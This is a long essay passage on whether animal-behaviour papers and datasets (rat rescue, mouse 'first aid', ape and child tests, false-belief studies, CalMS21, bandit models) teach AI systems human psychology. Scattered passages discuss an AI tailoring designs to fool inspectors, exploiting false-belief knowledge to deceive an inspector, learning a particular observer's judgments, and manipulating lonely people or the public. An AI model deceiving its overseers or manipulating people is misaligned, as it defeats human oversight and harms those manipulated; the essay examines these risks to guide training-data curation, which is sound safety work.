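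Biology predicts individuals poorly even when scientists measure it directly. Amador-Segovia and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen person from their suicide group would have more tags on the receptor gene than a randomly chosen person from the other group. The answer was 83 percent, and for gene activity it was 73 percent, where chance would give 50. These figures describe differences between groups and come from only 26 people. The researchers had brain tissue to work with, and a system that had only read about rats would know far less about any one person.

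This is a good answer to Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits. To tailor a transit plan to its inspectors, an AI would have to predict what they notice, which arguments they trust and what they expect a good plan to look like. These depend on the inspectors' training and experience, so knowing that early care affects stress hormones would hardly help.

The answer is weaker against large-scale manipulation, which doesn't require accurate predictions about each person. Someone who wants to influence a million people can sway many of them by using a tendency that most share, such as distress at separation from a partner. A system that talks to people could also start from such a tendency and learn how each person differs from their replies. Papers on licking and pair bonds are therefore a smaller problem for a system that only submits designs to a few engineers than for one that talks to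 the public.

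## Social behavior: rats that free a trapped companion

To learn whether rats feel for one another, scientists trap one rat and leave its companion free. Such a feeling can't be observed directly, unlike a mother rat licking her pups or a vole sitting beside its mate. The word "empathy" in these papers names the hypothesis being tested, so an editor does more damage by deleting it than by replacing "anxiety-like" with a time in seconds.

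### A tube with a door

*Helping a cagemate in need* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason, 2011) describes the experiment that began the current debate. The experimenters shut one rat in a tube in the middle of an arena and let its cagemate roam outside. The free rat could open the tube by tipping over its door, which took some force. In early trials, some rats had given up after a few days of failure. To prevent this, the experimenters opened the door halfway if the free rat hadn't opened it by a set time, and counted only the openings before then. Each pair had one session a day for 12 days.

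By the last few days, 23 of the 30 free rats were opening the door within minutes. They took about seven days to learn, on average. Only 5 of 40 control rats learned to do the same:

- 2 of 20 when the tube was empty
- 1 of 8 when it held a toy rat
- 2 of 12 when it was empty and a cagemate was loose behind a perforated screen

The researchers then changed the tube so that the trapped rat came out into a separate arena, where the free rat couldn't reach it. Nine rats that had already learned the task opened the door for a cagemate over about four weeks of testing, but gradually stopped when the tube was empty. The rats that had the empty tube first started opening the door again once the tube held a rat.

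In another version, the free rat had two tubes to open, one with a cagemate inside and the other with five chocolate chips. From the sixth day on, it opened both about equally fast. In 52 percent of trials the two rats "shared" the chocolate, though that word is an interpretation. The free rat ate 3.5 chips on average and the cagemate ate the rest, compared with 4.8 chips when the free rat had no companion.

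Ben-Ami Bartal and her colleagues concluded that rats open the tube to end distress, but did not determine whether that distress is the trapped rat's or their own. If a rat opens the tube only to relieve its own distress, its motive is less generous than the word "empathy" suggests.

Their manuscript ends with the hope of understanding why empathy fails in people with antisocial personality disorders. The version printed in the journal Science leaves this out, which doesn't weaken the experiment. The manuscript also mentions earlier findings that "human and non-human females" are more empathic than males, while the printed version has only "females". A filter that searched for the word "human" would find this statement about people only in the manuscript.

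### Company instead of empathy

Rats like to be near other rats. In 2014 Alan Silberberg and his colleagues argued that this could explain the results without any empathy. They noted that the rats in the Chicago experiments had learned to open the door when it led to contact, before they were tested without contact. When Silberberg's group began with the version that allowed no contact, the free rats didn't learn to open the door. Trapped rats also often went back into the tube after their release, which is odd if being inside distressed them. Free rats that had learned to touch the door kept touching it even when this released nobody.

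On this account, a rat leaves the tube at first because new things frighten it. As the fear wears off, both rats simply try to get close to each other.

The Chicago group responded with *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, which reports that rats given midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety, opened a tube for chocolate but not for a trapped cagemate. If rats freed cagemates for company, the drugged rats should have done so too. The group also cited an experiment in which rats let a cagemate out of a pool of water but didn't open the door when the pool was dry. They concluded that the chance of contact is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for helping.

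The drug result is good evidence that rats free cagemates and open containers of chocolate for different reasons. It doesn't show that they free cagemates out of empathy, because midazolam might also make company less attractive. The pool result is weaker evidence than it looks. Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues confirmed that rats would rather release a wet rat than a dry one, but traced the preference to two other rewards, contact with the released rat and being near the water.

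Later experiments added complications. Heslin and Brown (2021) found no preference for helping when rats had another opportunity for social interaction. In *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?*, rats that had released a companion many times kept opening the box when it was empty, unlike the rats in Chicago. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint* offers a third explanation in its title. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue in ants, points out that the free rats dug and bit at the tube much as ants do when a nestmate is trapped. Few people would attribute the ants' behavior to empathy, so the digging and biting can't be evidence of empathy in rats.

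Contact seems to matter a good deal while a rat is learning the task, and less afterward. This is compatible with mixed motives, and the dispute is unresolved.

Both sides justify their work by its relevance to people. American University's *Are Rats Empathetic?*, from the skeptics' laboratory, says that a lack of empathy is often a sign of mental illness in humans, and that the laboratory had a government grant to find out whether rats could serve as a model. *In search of prosociality in rodents* (Charron, Talbot and colleagues, 2024) begins with autism. *Why help others?* reviews rodents alongside young children and reports that people typically help because they find it rewarding in itself. The argument about rats does not depend on any of these statements.

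### Mice with unconscious companions

In 2025 several laboratories reported that mice care for companions under anesthesia. In *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe mice that sniffed and groomed an unresponsive partner, then bit its mouth and pulled its tongue, and stopped once it moved. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Lab Mice Appear to Offer ‘First Aid’ Care to Their Unconscious Companions*, the mice pulled the tongue in more than half of cases. When the experimenters put an object in the unconscious mouse's mouth, the other mouse removed the object 80 percent of the time. ScienceAlert adds that the mice ignored objects in the rectum or genitals.

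A companion's attention seems to wake an unconscious mouse sooner. In *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that mice with a companion got back on their feet faster than mice left alone, in groups of nine and ten. The researchers also pinched anesthetized mice on the tongue, a hind paw or the back, and only the tongue pinch clearly sped up recovery. Tongue pulling can therefore wake a mouse whether or not the companion intends to help.

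Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct oxytocin signaling pathways synergistically mediate rescue-like behavior in mice*, looked for a motive. Mice separated by a divider from an unconscious companion had higher levels of the stress hormone corticosterone than mice beside an awake one, and mice given a drug that blocks a stress signal licked an unconscious companion less. This suggests that seeing or smelling an unconscious mouse upsets them. They are probably not catching its distress, because an unconscious mouse presumably feels none. Sun, Wu and Hong (2025), in *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals*, also found that mice respond differently to unconscious companions than to awake, stressed ones.

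The reports conflict on some points. In the tongue-pulling study that also tested dead partners, mice treated them much like unconscious ones, but Cao's and Zhang's mice largely ignored the dead. Cao and Zhang each found that females did less for strangers than for cagemates, while males treated the two alike. Scientific American's *Mouse-to-Mouse Resuscitation*, however, reports that females in the first study sometimes tended strangers, which the study's researchers saw as a possible sign of greater female empathy. An AI looking for a general rule about sex and empathy in these papers would find contradictory evidence.

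Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, suspects that posture explains much of the first study's results. The unconscious and dead mice lay on their backs, which mice rarely do, and the "sleeping" mice that got little attention lay on their bellies. An open mouth on an upturned face may invite grooming. Posture would not explain why mice in the other laboratories ignored dead companions, unless those companions lay in a different position. Arakawa also objects to interpreting the behavior as kindness, because by the same logic cannibalism among mice would show a wish to murder.

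Peggy Mason, one of the scientists behind the 2011 rat experiment, is also unconvinced and thinks the mice are curious. Lambert (2025) reports in *Lab mice may give 'first aid' to unconscious mates* that the experimenters tested this by repeating the encounter over five days, and the behavior increased slightly instead of fading. Mason replied that mice might need longer to lose interest. She compared the unconscious mouse to someone who picks up $20 that she has dropped by mistake. That person is lucky, but Mason hasn't helped them. Her objection is partly to the name given to the behavior, as LeDoux's was to the word "fear".

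Using Mason's distinction, an editor can keep the hypothesis that pulling the tongue clears the airway and delete the claim that mice intend to help. The hypothesis is about what the behavior achieves, and it explains why researchers would compare objects in the mouth with objects in the rectum. The rat experiments are harder to edit because they were designed to find the motive.

### The same result in three versions

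Here is the main result of the 2011 experiment in three versions:

1. **Empathy.** Rats shared the distress of a trapped cagemate and learned to free it.
2. **Contact.** Rats wanted to be with a cagemate and learned to open the door between them.
3. **Door-opening times.** By the end of 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats were opening a tube within minutes when it held a cagemate, compared with 5 of 40 in the control conditions.

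If "people" replaces "rats" in the empathy version, the resulting statement is often true, and it applies to many situations besides freeing someone from a tube. It could help an AI predict that someone who sees a stranger suffer will give money or break a rule to help. It also suggests that people can be manipulated by faking distress. The prediction about people would be useful even if rats turned out to have no empathy.

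The contact version also correctly implies that people will work for company. A system could use this to exploit a lonely person, but it could learn much the same thing from the vole papers. The contact version would be a poor guide to why people give anonymously to people they will never meet.

A system would learn from the door-opening times that people probably let trapped companions out. That is also true, but it doesn't help predict donations or broken rules because it includes no motive. The interpretation is more general, which makes it more useful in new situations.

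A paper interpreting an experiment can also change its details. *Animal empathy reconsidered* illustrates the debate with a version in which a hungry rat frees its companion before going for the chocolate. In the actual experiment, the rats weren't short of food, and they opened the companion's tube and the chocolate tube equally fast. An AI trained on the adapted version would learn that rats are more self-sacrificing than the experiment showed, and might make the same mistake about people.

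### Why the controls need the hypothesis

Each comparison in the rat experiments tests a possible explanation:

| Arrangement | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Empty tube | Rats like opening doors |
| Toy rat in the tube | Rats open the tube for any object |
| Cagemate loose behind a screen | The presence of another rat is enough |
| Trapped rat leaves by a separate exit | Rats want contact |
| No-contact version first | Rats need contact to learn the task |
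| Midazolam | The free rat's own distress makes it act |

Without the right-hand column, a reader would have a list of odd things people have done to rats. The result from Silberberg's group would be especially hard to understand. Some rats opened a door that led to no contact, and others didn't. The order of the sessions matters only to someone wondering whether the rats that opened the door had learned to do so from earlier contact.

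Even a paper that stays close to the measurements needs this column. *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening* (Blystad, Andersen and Johansen, 2019) mainly reports how often and how quickly rats opened the tube, which they did sooner when it held a cagemate than when it was empty. But its abstract begins with the disagreement over empathy and contact, which is the reason for the comparison.

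These hypotheses are about rats, so they don't count as framing, and a paper stripped of its framing would keep them. An editor could try to replace "empathy", which is borrowed vocabulary, but "prosocial" would be a poor substitute because the 2011 manuscript defines prosocial actions as ones *intended* to benefit another. A program that scores human-like language could flag such words but couldn't identify which ones are part of a hypothesis.

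A better approach is to describe what each explanation predicts. The empathy hypothesis becomes "rats open the door when this ends another rat's stress", and the contact hypothesis becomes "rats open the door when this brings them closer to another rat". The same controls can test both. This wording weakens the link to human empathy, much as "defensive response" does for fear. But a system would still learn that one animal may work to end another's stress, and could apply that idea to people.

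Deleting the hypotheses altogether would do more harm than good. The controls were chosen to distinguish between motives, so a capable system could infer both the biology and the psychology from them. A weaker system could infer neither, and would be worse at designing the next experiment. The deletion would therefore mainly protect against systems that are less able to misuse what they read.

A system that designs enzymes or crops doesn't need any of these papers, so its developer should leave them out entirely. A system that studies how the brain controls social behavior needs the papers' competing explanations as much as their data. Its developer could delete the remarks about autism and personality disorders and lose almost nothing useful, but would have to accept that the system will learn something about why one animal helps another.

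## Apes and children given the same tests

In rodent research, people usually appear in the introduction, the conclusion and the design, but seldom as participants. In comparative cognition, the study of how different species learn and reason, researchers often give apes and children the same tests. The children's scores are part of the results, so they remain in a stripped paper. These papers are the clearest counterexample to the view that most of the human psychology is in the framing.

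### Sixteen tasks for three species

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged about two and a half to find out whether humans are more intelligent than other apes in general or have a special talent for learning from one another. If humans are more intelligent in general, the children should lead by a similar margin on every kind of task. If they have a special talent for learning from one another, children too young for school should handle objects about as well as apes do but do much better on tasks that involve other people.

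Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Ten were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward as its location changed. The other six were social, such as following a person's gaze or working out what someone had tried and failed to do. A human experimenter ran the tests for all three species. The table shows the percentage of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks.

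| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a reward by its noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Following a gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Understanding a failed attempt | 85 | 59 | 56 |

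The average scores favor the special talent, but children also did better than apes on the physical tasks that required them to judge a cause before acting. Herrmann and colleagues therefore consider whether humans are instead distinctively good at understanding hidden causes, including other people's intentions. They also chose social tasks that were relevant to human culture, which may have favored the children. And the apes, unlike the children, had to interact with another species, although earlier studies with the same social tasks found no evidence that this matters much.

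### What the scores teach about children

Without its framing, the paper would lose its opening remarks about human brains and culture and its closing remarks about human evolution. It would keep the children's scores and several findings about the children: girls did better than boys on the physical tasks, children with more self-control did better on the physical tasks but not the social ones, and shyness made no difference. An AI can learn about people from these results without a bridging statement, because the researchers measured people.

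The apes' scores are a much poorer guide to children. A system that guessed children would do as well as chimpanzees on each of the 16 tasks would be off by an average of 14 percentage points on the physical tasks and 29 on the social ones. If it guessed 50 percent every time, it would be off by about 23 points on both kinds. The chimpanzee scores would help it predict how children handle objects but mislead it about how they deal with people. Most of the extra error on the social tasks comes from the copying task, and without that task the two methods do about equally well on the rest. The 50 percent guess is also an arbitrary baseline. Even so, most of what a system could learn about human psychology from this paper is in the human data.

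### Deleting the human column

Even if an editor stripped the paper and also deleted the children's column from the table, a reader would still learn that children are worse than chimpanzees at using a stick. Herrmann and colleagues marked the scores that were significantly higher than another species' score, and three of the chimpanzee scores, including the one for using a stick, are marked as higher than the children's.

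The statistics also show that children took part. The tests compare six groups (three species, each divided by sex). The number beside each of the main results, 237, is the total number of participants minus the number of groups, so there were 243 participants. Subtracting the 138 apes leaves 105 children. Species accounts for about 72 percent of the variation in social scores. The two ape species had nearly the same social scores, so the missing group's scores must have been very different.

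To remove the children completely, an editor would have to get the original data and reanalyze it with apes alone. That would leave the comparison between the apes, in which chimpanzees did better than orangutans on tasks about space and causes, and about equally well on the social tasks. This comparison is useful primatology, but it can't answer the paper's question about what is special in humans.

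According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, scientists have given all or part of the Primate Cognition Test Battery to ten other primate species and four parrot species. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 monkeys and were surprised by how similar the monkeys' results were to those of apes.

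These papers often repeat the human result. Schmitt and colleagues mention in their abstract that children excel at social tasks, and the introduction to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes the 2007 comparison in more detail. *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* bases a hypothesis about apes on a finding about children. Other researchers had linked shyness in young children to better understanding of other minds, and bonobos are shyer than chimpanzees, so bonobos might be better at social tasks. A filter for framing should remove all of these human background facts, but if it misses one summary of the 2007 result, deleting the column from the original paper achieves little.

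### A test of false belief

Human psychology can be central to an experiment even when every participant is an ape. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) gave apes a test taken from research on infants. The apes had to anticipate what a man would do.

A false-belief test checks whether someone understands that other people can be mistaken. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the usual version for children. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk, and another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, but children don't usually pass such tests until after the age of four. Infants and apes can't answer in words, so researchers track where they look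 just before the character acts.

In one of the ape experiments, an apelike character called King Kong stole a man's stone and hid it in one of two boxes while the man watched. Kong then moved the stone to the other box and took it away. In one version, the man saw the move but not the removal, so he wrongly believed the stone was in the second box. In the other, he saw neither, so he wrongly believed it was in the first. An ape that always looked at the first hiding place, or always at the last, would be right in only one version.

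When the man came back and reached toward the middle, 22 of the 30 apes looked at one of the boxes, and 17 of those looked first at the one where he believed the stone was. In a similar experiment with Kong hiding in a haystack, 20 of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack looked at the expected one first. Chance could easily explain that result alone, but not the combined result for the 29 apes that took part in both experiments (P = 0.001).

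### What the apes' gaze shows

The apes might have solved the task without any idea of belief, just by expecting people to search for an object where they last saw it. Krupenye and colleagues acknowledge that this *behavior rule* could in principle explain success in any test where an object changes location.

In 2019, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues tried to rule it out in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. They first let each ape examine a cloth barrier up close. Some apes got a see-through barrier, and others got an opaque one that looked the same from a distance. All the apes then watched a video in which the man went behind such a barrier while Kong moved the object and took it away. If apes use their own experience to judge what the man can see, only those that had examined the opaque barrier should expect him to make a mistake.

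The two groups did not differ in where they looked first. But the apes that knew the barrier as opaque spent a significantly larger share of their looking time on the box where the man had last seen the object than the other group did (P = 0.033). This is some evidence against a simple behavior rule, though it comes from only one of two measures and 30 apes.

Another objection is that the apes were responding to the movement of objects and not to the man's beliefs. *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2017) checked this with an inanimate version of the task. Kano and colleagues say it ruled out such simple cues.

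The infant research behind the test has become less convincing. The original study reported data from 20 infants, most of whom seemed to anticipate the mistake. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) concluded that the procedure doesn't reliably make two-year-olds predict actions, so it can't show whether they understand false beliefs. Kulke (2018) reported that only one of four influential tests of this type replicated, and that it failed once the researchers controlled for other explanations. In a study by Kaltefleiter (2022), children did better than chance in one version of the task and worse than chance in the other.

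In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), 703 adults looked in different places depending on whether a character knew something, while the results for 521 toddlers were inconclusive. This makes apes' gaze harder to interpret, but it doesn't show that apes fail to understand beliefs.

### Renaming the task

The dispute over apes makes little difference to what an AI can learn about people from the 2016 paper, because that information is in the experiment's design, as it is with the psychiatric criteria in rat experiments. To score the apes' looks, the researchers had to define one box as the place where the man would mistakenly search. An AI that reads this in the methods section learns that people who miss a change act on what they saw before it. That is true of adults even if apes and toddlers don't understand this.

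Knowledge of false belief would be more useful for deceiving an inspector than most of what the rodent papers contain. A system with this knowledge can predict that an inspector who hasn't seen a fault will act as if there were none.

An editor could rename the test "search anticipation" and replace "false belief" with "last-seen location". The main result would then be that 17 of 22 apes looked first at the box where a man had last seen a stone. This version still teaches the behavior rule, which is all a system needs to predict where someone will search for a hidden object. The rule doesn't cover beliefs that come from a rumor or a forged document. But a capable system could work toward the broader idea of belief from the barrier experiment, in which the apes' looking depended on what they had reason to think the man could see. For a developer worried about deception, leaving out these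 papers is safer than renaming the test.

### Claims based on seven animals

The studies of apes described above are large for their field. *Trialling Meta-Research in Comparative Cognition* (Farrar, Altschul and colleagues, 2020) examined 116 experiments from 63 papers on how animals understand physical objects, and found a median sample of seven animals. Yet researchers often state their conclusions as facts about a species. Farrar and colleagues quote one abstract's claim that kea, a New Zealand parrot, "are capable of" judging how objects connect.

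A small sample can show what one animal can do. Farrar and colleagues mention a chimpanzee called Megan that succeeded in 80 of 100 trials with a trap tube, in which an animal has to get food out without letting it fall into a hole. Megan is very unlikely to have done so well by luck, but no other chimpanzee in that study did significantly better than chance, so the result doesn't show that chimpanzees in general can learn the task.

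In the survey by Farrar and colleagues, between 44 and 59 percent of the papers made positive claims about animals' cognitive abilities, depending on how strictly the coders defined such claims, and 10 to 17 percent made negative ones. Pairs of coders typically agreed on only about two thirds of the papers. The survey shows how easily a conclusion can go beyond the evidence from a sample, but Farrar and colleagues did not measure how often this happened or how often authors wrote about people. Farrar, Voudouris and Clayton (2021) add in *Replications, Comparisons, Sampling and the Problem of Representativeness in Animal Cognition Research* that small and unusual samples can make comparisons between groups meaningless.

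The human data in a comparison may be more reliable than the animal data, because a hundred children are much easier to recruit than a hundred crows. The children in the 2007 study all came from one German city, so their scores may not hold for children everywhere. But those scores probably describe toddlers in general better than results from seven kea describe the species.

### Comparative research without people

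The original claim is more accurate for the kind of research that Farrar and colleagues surveyed. Their sample covers more than 40 species, including New Caledonian crows, dogs and kea, and most of the tasks involve tools, strings or traps. If an editor removes the framing from a paper on crows and trap tubes, only the description of the task and the birds' results remain. A system might infer from them that people can also learn to avoid a trap, but that would hardly help it manipulate anyone.

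Much of the research with the 2007 battery is also fairly harmless once a developer removes its remarks about children, at least for the physical tasks. *The lemur baseline* compares lemurs with monkeys and apes, and a developer could keep its scores for tracking hidden food or judging quantities. Models of choice that scientists fit to several species, including humans, are harder to classify.

Excluding papers with human participants is not enough, however. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, a 2024 study, tests whether dogs can work out what someone else sees. The dogs' failure teaches a system very little about people, but the explanation of the test describes how a person's behavior depends on whether they can see an object. A developer would do better to sort these papers by task than by species, keeping those about traps and strings and leaving out those in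 which an animal has to predict what a person will do.

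## Animal tracking and choice data without the article

A developer could avoid editing animal papers by discarding the text and training a system on the underlying data files. This would exclude any remarks about clinicians or lonely teenagers. If animal data teach little about human psychology, these files should teach the least.

*Raw data* usually means the record closest to what the instruments captured, before anyone sorted or averaged it. But people make choices at each stage between an animal and a published result. A camera films two mice, software turns the film into positions, an observer names what the mice are doing, and a statistician compares how often they do it. How much human psychology a file contains depends on which stage it comes from.

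### Two mice as 28 numbers

Sun, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The Multi-Agent Behavior Dataset*, describe CalMS21, a public collection of mouse data from the California Institute of Technology. An experimenter put a white mouse, male or female, into the home cage of a black male and filmed the two from above for up to ten minutes. Software located seven points on each mouse: the nose, both ears, the base of the neck, both hips and the base of the tail. Each point has a horizontal and a vertical position, so the two mice produce 28 numbers per frame, or 50,400 a minute at 30 frames a second. The collection has about 6 million unlabeled frames and more than 1 million in which trained observers labeled the behavior.

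Even the coordinates reflect human choices. For the labeled part, the researchers left out videos in which the resident mouse ignored or avoided the newcomer, because they wanted more examples of the behaviors they study. A system trained on the remaining videos would overestimate how often mice interact.

The files also lack much of the information a psychologist would want. Sun and colleagues point out that a mouse's housing and its social and sexual experience affect how it behaves in this test, but the files don't include the animals' histories or identify individual mice from one film to the next. Nobody could use the files to find out whether mice that lived alone attack more often, or whether a mouse that loses one fight backs down in the next. The findings on maternal licking came from comparing groups of rats, and these files don't mark any such groups.

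### Attack, mount and investigate

The observers labeled each video frame as attack, mounting, close investigation (one mouse sniffing the other) or "other". In smaller sets of videos, they marked seven more behaviors, including "approach", "disengaged" and "mount-attempt".

These labels are already interpretations. An observer who writes "mount-attempt" has seen one mouse move against another in a certain way and inferred an aim, which the coordinates don't record. "Disengaged" similarly suggests that a mouse has lost interest.

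Later users of the data can add their own interpretations. *MSGL-Transformer* (2026), which tests a program for recognizing rodent behavior, describes mounting in CalMS21 as "reflecting dominance behavior". That is unlikely to be true of every case, because some intruders were female and another label is "intromission", a part of mating. A system that learned this description would misclassify some mating as dominance behavior.

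The behavior names correspond to patterns in the animals' movements. In a 2021 competition, the best program labeled the three main behaviors from coordinates with an average F1 score of 0.86. This score runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and missed frames. For the seven additional behaviors, some of them very rare, the best score was only about one third. The simpler programs made many of their mistakes on the main behaviors at transitions from one behavior to another, where the observers' own labels may be unreliable.

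Sun and colleagues call such labeling "inherently subjective", and they based a second contest on the disagreement among observers. Programs had to imitate how each of five people from the same laboratory labeled videos, given six ten-minute videos that the person had labeled. The winning program learned a set of numbers to represent each observer's style. By this measure, observers 3 and 4 were similar to each other and different from the rest.

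In the dataset's standard documentation questionnaire, the researchers answered "No" when asked whether the data relate to people. That answer is correct for the mice, but a program that learns how observer 3 labels a scuffle gets better at predicting a person's judgments, which counts as leakage. The program learns very little this way, and the knowledge would mainly be useful for fooling observer 3. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about this kind of knowledge because it concerns what a particular inspector will accept.

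The documentation also contains ordinary framing, such as the statement that tools for analyzing behavior help scientists study conditions like autism and post-traumatic stress disorder. A developer who wanted data only about mice would have to separate the coordinates from both the labels and the documentation.

### Categories found without labels

An algorithm can sort movements without anyone naming them first. It typically ignores where the animals are in the cage, represents their posture and motion as numbers, and groups similar stretches of movement. The output is a list of numbered categories, so a drug effect that an observer might report as fewer attacks would appear as a decrease in category 14.

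Sun and colleagues cite studies in which the categories an algorithm found in films of animals distinguished species and strains and detected the effects of drugs. Researchers can also often match these categories to familiar behaviors by watching the films afterward. An algorithm may therefore rediscover something close to "attack", but if the data label it only "category 14", an AI has no word to connect it with human anger. Using such categories removes borrowed vocabulary more completely than replacing "anxiety-like" with a time in seconds, because even the choice of what to measure no longer depends on a psychiatric idea.

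Human categories can return when someone has to judge the result. AIcrowd's *MABe 2022* (2022), the page for a later competition in the series, acknowledges that the field has no agreed standard for a good description of movement found without labels. The organizers released new data on mice, flies, and pairs of ants and beetles. According to AIcrowd's *MABe 2022 Mouse Triplets* (2022), they scored the mouse entries on hidden tasks, such as detecting actions that experimenters had defined or telling two strains of mice apart. A program can tell the strains apart without any human idea of behavior, but it does well at detecting the actions by preserving the distinctions that experimenters care about.

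A developer can also choose data in which social motives hardly come up. *Mouse Lockbox Dataset* (2025) offers more than 110 hours of film of single mice solving mechanical puzzles, 13 percent of it labeled by humans. An observer can describe a mouse moving a latch without guessing what it feels about another mouse, though even here the researchers give the length of the film as "playtime".

### A choice between two ports

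Records of choices are even simpler. In a *two-armed bandit* task, named after the slot machines called one-armed bandits, an animal repeatedly chooses between two options that give rewards with different probabilities. A rat might choose by poking its nose into a left or a right port. The probabilities change over time, so the rat has to keep learning. The record is just a list: left, reward; left, nothing; right, reward.

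Scientists model these choices with a rule that assigns each port a value, which is the reward expected from it. After each choice, the Rescorla-Wagner rule updates the value of the chosen port:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

Suppose both ports have a value of 0.40 and the learning rate is 0.2. The rat chooses left and gets a reward, which counts as 1. The left port's new value is 0.40 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.52. Without a reward, it would have fallen to 0.32.

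A second formula turns the values into a prediction:

probability of choosing left = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (left value − right value)))

The number b sets how strongly choices depend on the difference between the values. If b is 3, the single reward raises the probability of choosing left from 50 to about 59 percent. *Adding a Forgetting Mechanism*, a tutorial on these models, also lowers the value of the unchosen option. If the right port's value falls from 0.40 to 0.36, the probability of choosing left rises to about 62 percent.

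Nothing in these formulas is specific to rats. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* uses formulas with the same basic parts to describe how language models choose in bandit tasks. A good fit of these formulas to both rats and people would therefore be weak evidence that their minds have much in common.

### Programs for people, rats and flies

In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search for short programs that predict a subject's next choice from its earlier choices and rewards. The language model edited programs, the researchers scored each one on real data, and the language model then edited the better ones further. They ran the search for people, rats and fruit flies, and for each species it found programs that predicted choices better than the best existing model.

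A year later, an overlapping team (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) extended this work in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*. They used a newer search method and added monkeys and a second rat task, in which a choice leads to a reward through an uncertain intermediate step. They searched for programs using half of the subjects in each dataset and tested those programs on the other half.

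Their score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a program gave to the choices the subjects actually made. A program that gave 0.5 to one choice and 0.8 to the next would score √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63. The table compares the best-fitting programs with scientists' own models and with neural networks, which can predict choices well but are hard to interpret. The differences are in percentage points.

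| Subjects and task | Compared with scientists' model | Compared with neural network |
|---|---|---|
| People, four keys | +5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats, two ports | +0.5 | No clear difference |
| Rats, two-step task | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| Fruit flies, two odors | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Monkeys, three images | +0.5 | +1.0 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the tasks had different numbers of options and some of the older models were probably better than others. But the small gains for the two-port rats and the flies suggest that those choice records contain little that scientists' models hadn't already captured. Neural networks did no better, even though they can represent far more complicated patterns.

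Kasenberg and colleagues describe the models for different datasets as "quite different":

- **People.** The latest reward replaced the old value of a key instead of adjusting it gradually, as if people were simply remembering what the key last paid.
- **Rats at two ports.** Several learning processes ran at once and influenced one another.
- **Fruit flies.** Learning was gradual, but its speed changed with how often the fly had recently chosen an odor.
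- **Monkeys.** A separate variable tracked how new an image was, whereas earlier models had treated novelty as a kind of reward.

The human program led to a surprising prediction, which the researchers confirmed in the data. A reward on the latest trial made people more likely to repeat their choice, but rewards from two to ten trials earlier made them more likely to switch. The standard learning rule predicts that those earlier rewards also encourage repetition. An AI that learned the standard rule from animal papers and applied it to this task would get the effect of the earlier rewards backwards.

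These differences can't all be attributed to species, because the tasks differed too. The people pressed four keys for between 1 and 100 points, while the rats at the two ports either got a reward or didn't. The two rat tasks also produced different programs. The team fitted and tested programs separately for each dataset, so its results don't show how well a rat program would predict a person's choices, which is what a developer would most like to know.

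The programs also relied on both the choices and the editing language model's knowledge of the research literature. The model gave variables names such as "perseveration", and its instructions sometimes told it to try an idea common in the field. An AI without a human model couldn't draw on all of that, but it could still learn from the choices in other ways. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, found that networks with only one to four units often predicted choices better than classical models.

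### What choices leave out

A system trained only on rat or fly choices could learn that rewards affect what an animal does next, that the value of a neglected option can fade, and that animals sometimes repeat a choice out of habit. If it applied these regularities to people, it might predict that someone will return to a café after a good lunch, or that a gambler will stay at a machine that has just paid out. These predictions would be crude, but a betting app designer could use them, and Skladany's proposed ban is partly aimed at such uses.

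Withholding animal data might not prevent this. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* raises the possibility that neural networks trained on neuroscience tasks could behave like people through statistical learning alone. If so, a system trained on simulated slot machines could acquire some of the same regularities without data on rats' choices.

Choice records reveal much less about what people believe. A rat choosing between two ports has nobody to deceive and nobody whose mistakes it must anticipate, unlike the apes that watched King Kong move a stone. A system also can't learn from the rat's choices what a promise means, or why an engineer might hesitate to contradict a senior colleague. Each CalMS21 film shows two mice, so a system could learn how one moves in response to the other, but not about lasting rank, because the files don't track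 individuals from one meeting to the next.

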